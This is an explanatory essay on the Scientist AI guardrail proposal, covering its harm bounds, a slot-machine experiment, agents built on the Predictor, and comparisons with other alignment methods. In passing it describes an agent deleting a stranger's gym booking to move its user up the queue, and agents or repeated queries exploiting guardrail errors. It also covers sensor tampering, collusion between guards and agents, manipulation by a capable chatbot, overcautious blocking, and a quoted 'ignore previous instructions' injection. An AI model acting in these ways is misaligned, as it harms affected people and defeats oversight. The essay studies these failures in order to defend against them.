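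### A bound when observations depend on one another

The other main result drops the assumption of independence, which rarely holds for an agent whose earlier actions affect what it sees later. It relies on the fact that data generated by the true theory seldom count heavily against it. For any $\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of that posterior to a share price that nobody can expect to rise. The chance that such a price ever reaches twenty times its starting value is at most one in twenty. So if C is true and has a prior of 0.2, the chance that its posterior ever drops below 0.01, a twentieth of that prior, is at most 5 percent.

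This leads directly to a weak bound on harm, which holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$h(T^*) \;\le\; \max_T \frac{P(T \mid D)\,h(T)}{\delta\,P(T^*)}$$

In the example, with C true and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.09 / 0.01 = 9. This bound on the probability of harm is uninformative, because no probability exceeds 1.

The stronger version uses a shortlist. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm on the shortlist. For theories A, B and C, the choice of $\alpha$ makes a large difference:

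| Value of $\alpha$ | Theories on the shortlist | Highest estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/3 | A | 0 |
| Above 0.1, up to 1/3 | A and B | 0.1 |
| 0.1 or below | A, B and C | 0.9 |

If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is always on the shortlist and the guardrail never underestimates the harm. If C is the true theory, a 95 percent guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.01.

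Real systems would need a far smaller $\alpha$. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior probability of very roughly $10^{-30}$, and a 95 percent guarantee requires an $\alpha$ twenty times smaller than that. Data can push many false theories below that level. If each observation halved a false theory's weight relative to the true one, about a hundred observations would be enough.

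The difficult cases are theories that agree with the true one about everything observed so far and differ only about harm. A theory could copy the true one and add that planting tulips next Tuesday will cause a disaster. The extra bits needed to describe this addition lower the theory's prior, but no observation before Tuesday counts against it. With an $\alpha$ that small, the guardrail could forbid almost anything. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

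The same persistence helps against tampering. Suppose a sensor records whether harm has occurred. One theory defines harm as what actually happens and counts tampering as a harm, and the other defines it as what the sensor records. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights don't change. Say the theory about actual harm has a weight of 0.04 and the theory about the sensor has 0.96. For an action that would disable the sensor, the average estimate of harm is 0.04, so a threshold of 0.05 allows the action. A shortlist with an $\alpha$ of 0.04 or less contains both theories and blocks the action before any tampering has occurred.

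### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on an imaginary slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features increase the payout. The agent first treats all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, then learns from the payouts, which vary randomly around each arm's average. It tends to choose arms it expects to pay well, but if a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues made the most profitable arms the most dangerous to model conflicts between profit and safety.

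An episode lasted up to 25 pulls, ending early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The results cover 10,000 episodes for each guardrail, at several thresholds for the acceptable risk per pull.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, but many at 10 percent |
| Averages over the theories | No explosions at low thresholds but frequent ones at higher thresholds, with generally less reward than the guardrail that knows the truth |
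| Shortlist with $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely rejects an arm, so explosions are frequent |
| Shortlist with $\alpha$ near 0 | Rejects almost everything, so there are few explosions and little reward |
| Theory with the highest posterior times harm | About as conservative as the shortlist with $\alpha$ near 0 |

A 10 percent threshold is unsafe even with perfect knowledge, because 25 pulls that each carry a 10 percent risk lead to an explosion 93 percent of the time. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the shortlist performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the average.

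The experiment also tests what happens when the most probable theory replaces the average, though the paper does not present it that way. The second most probable theory can never have more than half of the top two theories' combined weight, so for any $\alpha$ above one half, the shortlist contains only the most probable theory. The frequent explosions when $\alpha$ is near 1 result from a guardrail that relies on that theory alone.

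In a further 10,000 episodes, with arms chosen at random and no explosions or rejections, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the shortlist's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. Each of the 1,024 lists has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theory guarantees this only with a frequency of:

$$1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$$

The guarantee is empty once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of $\alpha$, the estimates were still high enough far more often than the guarantee requires. But for arms with a true risk of 50 percent, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate. The overall figure was good because of the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

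### Finding the cautious theory in practice

A computer can check all 1,024 theories of the slot machine, but not every theory of the real world. The 2024 paper suggests sampling at a low "temperature", which means raising each theory's score to a power and then drawing theories in proportion to the results. In the example with A, B and C, drawing in proportion to posterior times harm picks C three times in four. If the system first raises the scores to the fourth power, it picks C almost 99 percent of the time. As the power increases, the sampler turns into a maximizer, so the same trained network could either sample or maximize.

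When the network's estimates contain errors, maximization makes the guardrail more cautious if it searches over theories, and easier to defeat if an agent searches over actions. A guardrail that searches for alarming theories will tend to find those whose harm or probability the network has overestimated, and will block too much. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail accepts will tend to find those whose harm the network has underestimated. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

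### The guardrail in later versions

The 2025 proposal contains both approaches. In one passage, Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to estimate the expected probability of harm across all plausible readings of a safety rule. In another, they want it to block an action if the probability of a violation exceeds the threshold under any plausible reading. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a safety rule has three plausible readings and the threshold is 20 percent. If the probability of a violation is 90 percent under one reading but the weighted average across all three is 12 percent, the first test allows the action and the second blocks it.

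By July 2026 the Guardrail relied on the Predictor's estimate, which approximates the average, instead of on a worst-case theory. Two features of the new design make up for some of the lost caution. Bengio and colleagues want a conservative threshold to allow for errors in the estimate, and they suggest future work on a separate estimator of those errors, which could be used to adjust the threshold. The Guardrail also measures risk in log-odds, which makes it sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose the chance of a disaster is one in a million if the system withholds an answer, but a theory with a posterior of 0.001 predicts that releasing the answer will certainly cause the disaster. Releasing it raises the average estimate to only about 0.001, far below 5 percent. But it adds about 6.9 to the log-odds, so a strict threshold would block the answer without any search for the worst case.

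If an alarming theory has a posterior probability of 0.001, a system that averages 1,000 random draws will miss it 37 percent of the time. Maximization could instead find the theory and give it to the Explainer as a statement to consider. The Predictor would estimate the statement's probability at 0.001, and the system could multiply the predicted harm by that figure, so the posterior would still determine how much the theory counted. This works only if the Predictor is accurate at such low probabilities.

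## Objections that the danger lies in how the answers are used

Even if a finished Predictor averages over theories correctly, aims only at the truth and has no goals, some critics would still call it dangerous because people and programs will act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues raised the same worry in 2025, writing that even a system that only answers questions can count as an agent acting through its users.

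### Dangerous plans from honest answers

Imagine that someone asks how to cure cancer and the system describes a plan that would probably work. The plan includes building a powerful AI agent to run the research. The user builds it, and the agent escapes control. The argument behind this story has four premises:

1. People will ask the system how to achieve difficult goals.
2. An honest answer gives the steps most likely to succeed.
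3. For some goals, the steps most likely to succeed are dangerous.
4. People will follow the answer because the system is usually right.

If all four hold, the people who carry out the plan supply the goal and the power to act that the Predictor lacks.

The second premise needs some care because the Predictor returns probabilities, not plans. A person or another program must propose the plans, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to work. Suppose one plan has a 30 percent chance of curing a disease and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, while another has a 60 percent chance of a cure and a 20 percent chance of a disaster. A program that ranks plans by their chance of success will put the more dangerous one first, even though all four probabilities are honest.

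The reply is that nobody selected these probabilities for their effects. An AI with a hidden goal might understate the second plan's 20 percent risk of disaster to get the plan carried out, whereas the Predictor would report that risk whenever asked. The Guardrail estimates how much each answer would raise the risk of harm. Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.1 percent if the system withholds the second plan, and there is an even chance that somebody carries the plan out after reading it. Releasing the plan would then raise the risk to about 10 percent, and any sensible threshold would block it.

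This reply holds only as far as the Guardrail is accurate. The Guardrail checks only for the harms its designers specified, and it has to predict what readers will do with an answer. A search for plans will also tend to find the Guardrail's mistakes, as an agent's search for actions does. If the Guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in a thousand and its errors are independent, a user who submits a single dangerous plan will almost always be refused, but a program that tries 5,000 of them has a better than 99 percent chance of getting at least one through.

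*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that forecast the results of current AI agents' actions. Giving the forecasts more influence over the agent did not steadily improve safety. Letting the forecasts constrain the agent's actions could provide useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the guardrail could stop agents from finishing their tasks and cost much more to run. The results show that adding a predictor to an agent is not enough to make it safe, but they don't refute the Scientist AI design, because none of the forecasters tested was a Scientist AI.

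### Deliberate misuse

Some users will want to cause harm. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of someone who asks how to build a bomb. The Guardrail would estimate a high probability of danger, and the system would refuse to answer. He thinks society should choose the threshold for refusal, and it may tolerate more risk of some harms than of others. The system's honesty does not protect against such a user and could make things worse, because accurate advice about weapons is more useful than inaccurate advice.

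Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to make the system partly robust to prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in text that an AI will read. The Predictor would receive the words "ignore previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote them, rather than as a command to follow.

None of this stops someone who controls the whole system from deleting the Guardrail. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe how a bad actor could then use the Predictor as an agent by asking it what to do next, acting on its answer, and feeding back what happened. They call for security around the system and for laws, as well as technical guardrails.

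Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than people losing control of AI, partly because he now sees a technical way to avoid losing control. To prevent such a dictatorship, he suggests a treaty in which countries agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

### Agents built on the Predictor

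Well-meaning developers could build the same loop with a few lines of code that always pick the action with the highest estimated chance of achieving a goal. As with the classifier of chess moves, the combined system would be an agent, and a better Predictor would make it more capable. Such systems are in high demand. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, wrote that the biggest practical objection had until recently been that "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn't one".

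The 2026 guarantee covers only the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave safety cases for agents built on it to future work. Bengio had already said more about such agents in the April 2026 interview. He acknowledged that his talks had focused on predictors without goals, and said that the next step after the guardrail was a capable agent with the same kind of safety guarantee.

This agent would ask the Predictor how likely an action $a$ is to achieve both the user's goal $G$ and a safety goal $S$ in a context $c$:

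$$Q(G \text{ and } S \mid c, \mathrm{do}(a))$$

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair a security flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Suppose a quick patch has a 95 percent chance of repairing the flaw and a 20 percent chance of interrupting the service, while for a slower patch the chances are 85 and 1 percent. If the two outcomes are independent, the quick patch has a 76 percent chance of repairing the flaw without interrupting the service and the slower one has an 84 percent chance, so the agent chooses the slower one.

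But a third patch, with a 99 percent chance of a repair and a 10 percent chance of an interruption, would score 0.89, higher than either of the others. Because the joint probability lets the agent accept more risk in exchange for a higher chance of success, the design also needs a separate limit on harm. Lu and Bengio set this limit with safety thresholds that an action must meet before it can go ahead.

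Scoring every possible action would take too long, so a network called a *policy* would propose which ones to score. If developers trained the policy separately by reinforcement learning, it might learn to exploit the Guardrail's mistakes, much as users find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest between the two is "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. So he would use the same network for both jobs, and train it so that the policy is not over-optimized wherever the Guardrail is uncertain. The network could learn which actions achieve which goals from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without rewards for its own actions.

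That solution is not available when the Predictor monitors somebody else's agent, because the people running the monitor do not control how the agent was trained. Bengio proposes this kind of monitoring in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*. If the agent is much more capable than the monitor, the people running the monitor may face the contest that he considers hopeless.

### What an agent would need to prove

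Bengio said in the interview that the mathematics behind the Predictor's guarantee could be reused for the agent. The July 2026 paper does not include a proof for the agent, and parts of its argument for the Predictor do not apply to the agent.

$C_{\text{bad}}$, the limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction, is supposed to be small because training never favours a Predictor for the effects of its answers. A policy, however, is useful only if it favours actions for their effects. It might be possible to train a policy without a reward, by having the network estimate how probable each action is given that the goals are achieved. The data and the prior would still determine the correct answer. But the policy would share a network with the Guardrail, so someone would have to show that learning to reach goals does not distort the Guardrail's estimates of harm.

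The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare would also need replacing. It assumes that serious harm takes many coordinated errors, which a network is unlikely to make by chance. An agent coordinates its actions on purpose, so a single gap in the definition of harm might be enough for it to cause serious harm. Bengio and colleagues write that finding a definition that withstands optimization "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They can accept an imperfect definition for the Predictor because its training never searches for ways around it. An agent searching for the most effective action that passes the safety check would be searching for ways around the definition.

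When the Guardrail rejects an output, the Predictor can usually just withhold its answer, but an agent that stops halfway through installing a patch may leave the service broken. The 2026 paper says that an agent needs a conservative default action for such cases, but leaves its design open.

### Learning causes without acting

Other critics doubt that a system without agency could do much science. They argue that scientists look for causes, and that observations often fit more than one causal explanation. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations, but running an experiment is an action. A system that never acts will therefore stay uncertain about things that an agent could find out.

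Suppose that half the people in a study have a certain compound in their blood. Of these people, 80 percent are ill, compared with 20 percent of the others. Either the compound causes the illness or the illness produces the compound, leaving aside the possibility that something else causes both. Write $C$ for having the compound and $I$ for being ill. The first theory starts with the compound and the second with the illness, but they predict equally many people with both:

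$$P(C)\,P(I \mid C) = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4 = P(I)\,P(C \mid I)$$

The other three combinations match too. The theories therefore have the same likelihood however many people the study observes. If their priors are equal, each theory's posterior stays at 0.5.

The two theories predict different results if doctors removed the compound from everyone. If the compound causes the illness, 20 percent of people would be ill. If the illness produces the compound, 50 percent would still be ill. Doctors could test this by removing the compound from 20 randomly chosen people. If 4 of them were ill afterwards, the result would favour the first theory by about 47 to 1.

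Without the experiment, Scientist AI would average the two theories' predictions and estimate the chance of illness after removal at 35 percent. This estimate would not identify the correct theory, but it would avoid risking a patient's health by relying on only one of them. The objection is correct that more observations of the same kind would never improve this answer.

The system would have other evidence, though. Bengio and colleagues require its causal models to respect the order of events, so if the compound always appeared years before the illness, the illness could not have caused the compound. The dataset would also include the results of past experiments. And some causal questions don't need an answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an object's mass in kilograms and its mass in pounds, where data cannot show which determines the other.

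Where a new experiment is necessary, the Predictor can help to choose it. A standard measure of an experiment's value is its *expected information gain*, the average amount by which its result would reduce uncertainty about the theories:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Ent}(T \mid D) - \sum_{o} P(o \mid D)\,\mathrm{Ent}(T \mid D, o)$$

Here $o$ is a possible result and $\mathrm{Ent}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when two theories are equally probable. In the example, observing one more person yields no information, while removing the compound from one person yields about 0.07 bits on average.

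In the 2025 plan, the system proposes informative experiments, the Guardrail screens out dangerous or unethical ones, and people carry out or simulate the rest. Bengio and colleagues recognised that a search for information could go wrong, for instance by favouring experiments that tamper with the source of the information. They suggested preventing the system from considering such experiments.

The 2026 version also lets the Scaffold search databases and run code, but only to make the current answer more accurate. The results may enter the Predictor only as context for the question. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, it must be scored on how much it improves the match to the posterior, not on any effect on the world. Training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would violate the conditions of the safety argument.

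The system can learn about causes as long as someone else runs the experiments, but it may learn more slowly than a rival system that runs thousands of them without waiting for permission. Automating the experiments would close that gap. Bengio accepts that this would make the whole system an agent, and there is still no adequate safety argument for agents.

### How Scientist AI compares with other methods

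A safe system might go unused if it is slower or weaker than its rivals. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider this the central weakness of Scientist AI. They examined whether each of seven safety methods, including Scientist AI, might fail under seven conditions. Three of the other methods train a model on feedback from people, from another AI, or from a weaker supervisor ("weak-to-strong" training). In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Representation engineering changes the internal signals that represent concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for AI assistants, and developers then train a stronger AI on the combined work.

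| Condition | Does Scientist AI fail? | Other methods that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Yes | Iterated amplification, and possibly debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Unclear in the summary, yes in the discussion | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | No | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
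| AI systems collude | Unclear | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | No | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | No | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Safety training generalizes in dangerous ways | No | All six |

Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They expect systems trained in this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt decision makers to use the ordinary ones. They also suggest that agency might emerge almost inevitably in a capable enough system. Even without agency, a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people into giving it more tools, or people could misuse it. A system that guards an agent might collude with it, although they think a system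 without agency would plausibly not collude.

The favourable ratings mostly follow from the absence of agency. Dung and Mai say that a system arguably has to be an agent to fake good behaviour. That is reasonable, but the safety case still has to establish that training will produce a system without agency. They also see no particular reason to expect broad misbehaviour after narrow training, because the system would not go through the usual pretraining and reinforcement learning. That reasoning would not apply to a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model.

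Their last rating, on generalization, looks too generous. They reason that Scientist AI does not need safety training because it removes agency instead. But its honesty still depends on the network using factual wording correctly in subjects where the data contain only what people have said, and that also depends on how training generalizes.

Bengio disagrees about the cost. He told 80,000 Hours that training should not cost much more than it does now, because only the objective and the treatment of the data would change. Running a Scientist AI as a monitor beside an equally large agent would roughly double the computing cost. He also expects the system to be more capable than current models, because its explanations have to be consistent with one another. Wiblin was sceptical because companies would then already have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio answered that competition keeps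 them focused on small improvements to their present methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. Settling the question would require training such a system. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects would be better placed than private companies to accept a loss of performance.

### One layer among several

An unreliable method can still be worth having if it fails in different situations from the others. Dung and Mai imagine ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in only one of ten billion cases. If the methods always fail together, the combination still fails 10 percent of the time, so nine of the ten add nothing. By this reasoning, Scientist AI is valuable mainly because its ratings differ so much from those of the methods that companies use today.

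Lu and Bengio took a similar view in September 2026, presenting the Predictor as one possible supervisor within a larger system. In that system, ordinary software limits which tools, data and networks an agent can reach, and independent checks confirm that an action is authorised and aimed at the right target. A separate monitor watches the agent through a one-way channel that the agent cannot influence. If an action fails a check, the system might send it to a person for approval or require the agent to revise its plan.

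One of their examples shows why prediction alone would be a poor defence. An Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The man told it to undo this, but it couldn't. A good Predictor might have foreseen the harm, but the booking software could have prevented it without a forecast by checking whose reservation it was. But that check would not stop an agent from doing damage with its own user's bookings, and a forecast would be more useful there.

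The benefit of layers depends on keeping them separate. In the agent that Bengio described, the policy and the Guardrail would share one network, so a single mistaken belief could lead the policy to propose a harmful action and the Guardrail to approve it. A rule in the booking software would not depend on that belief.
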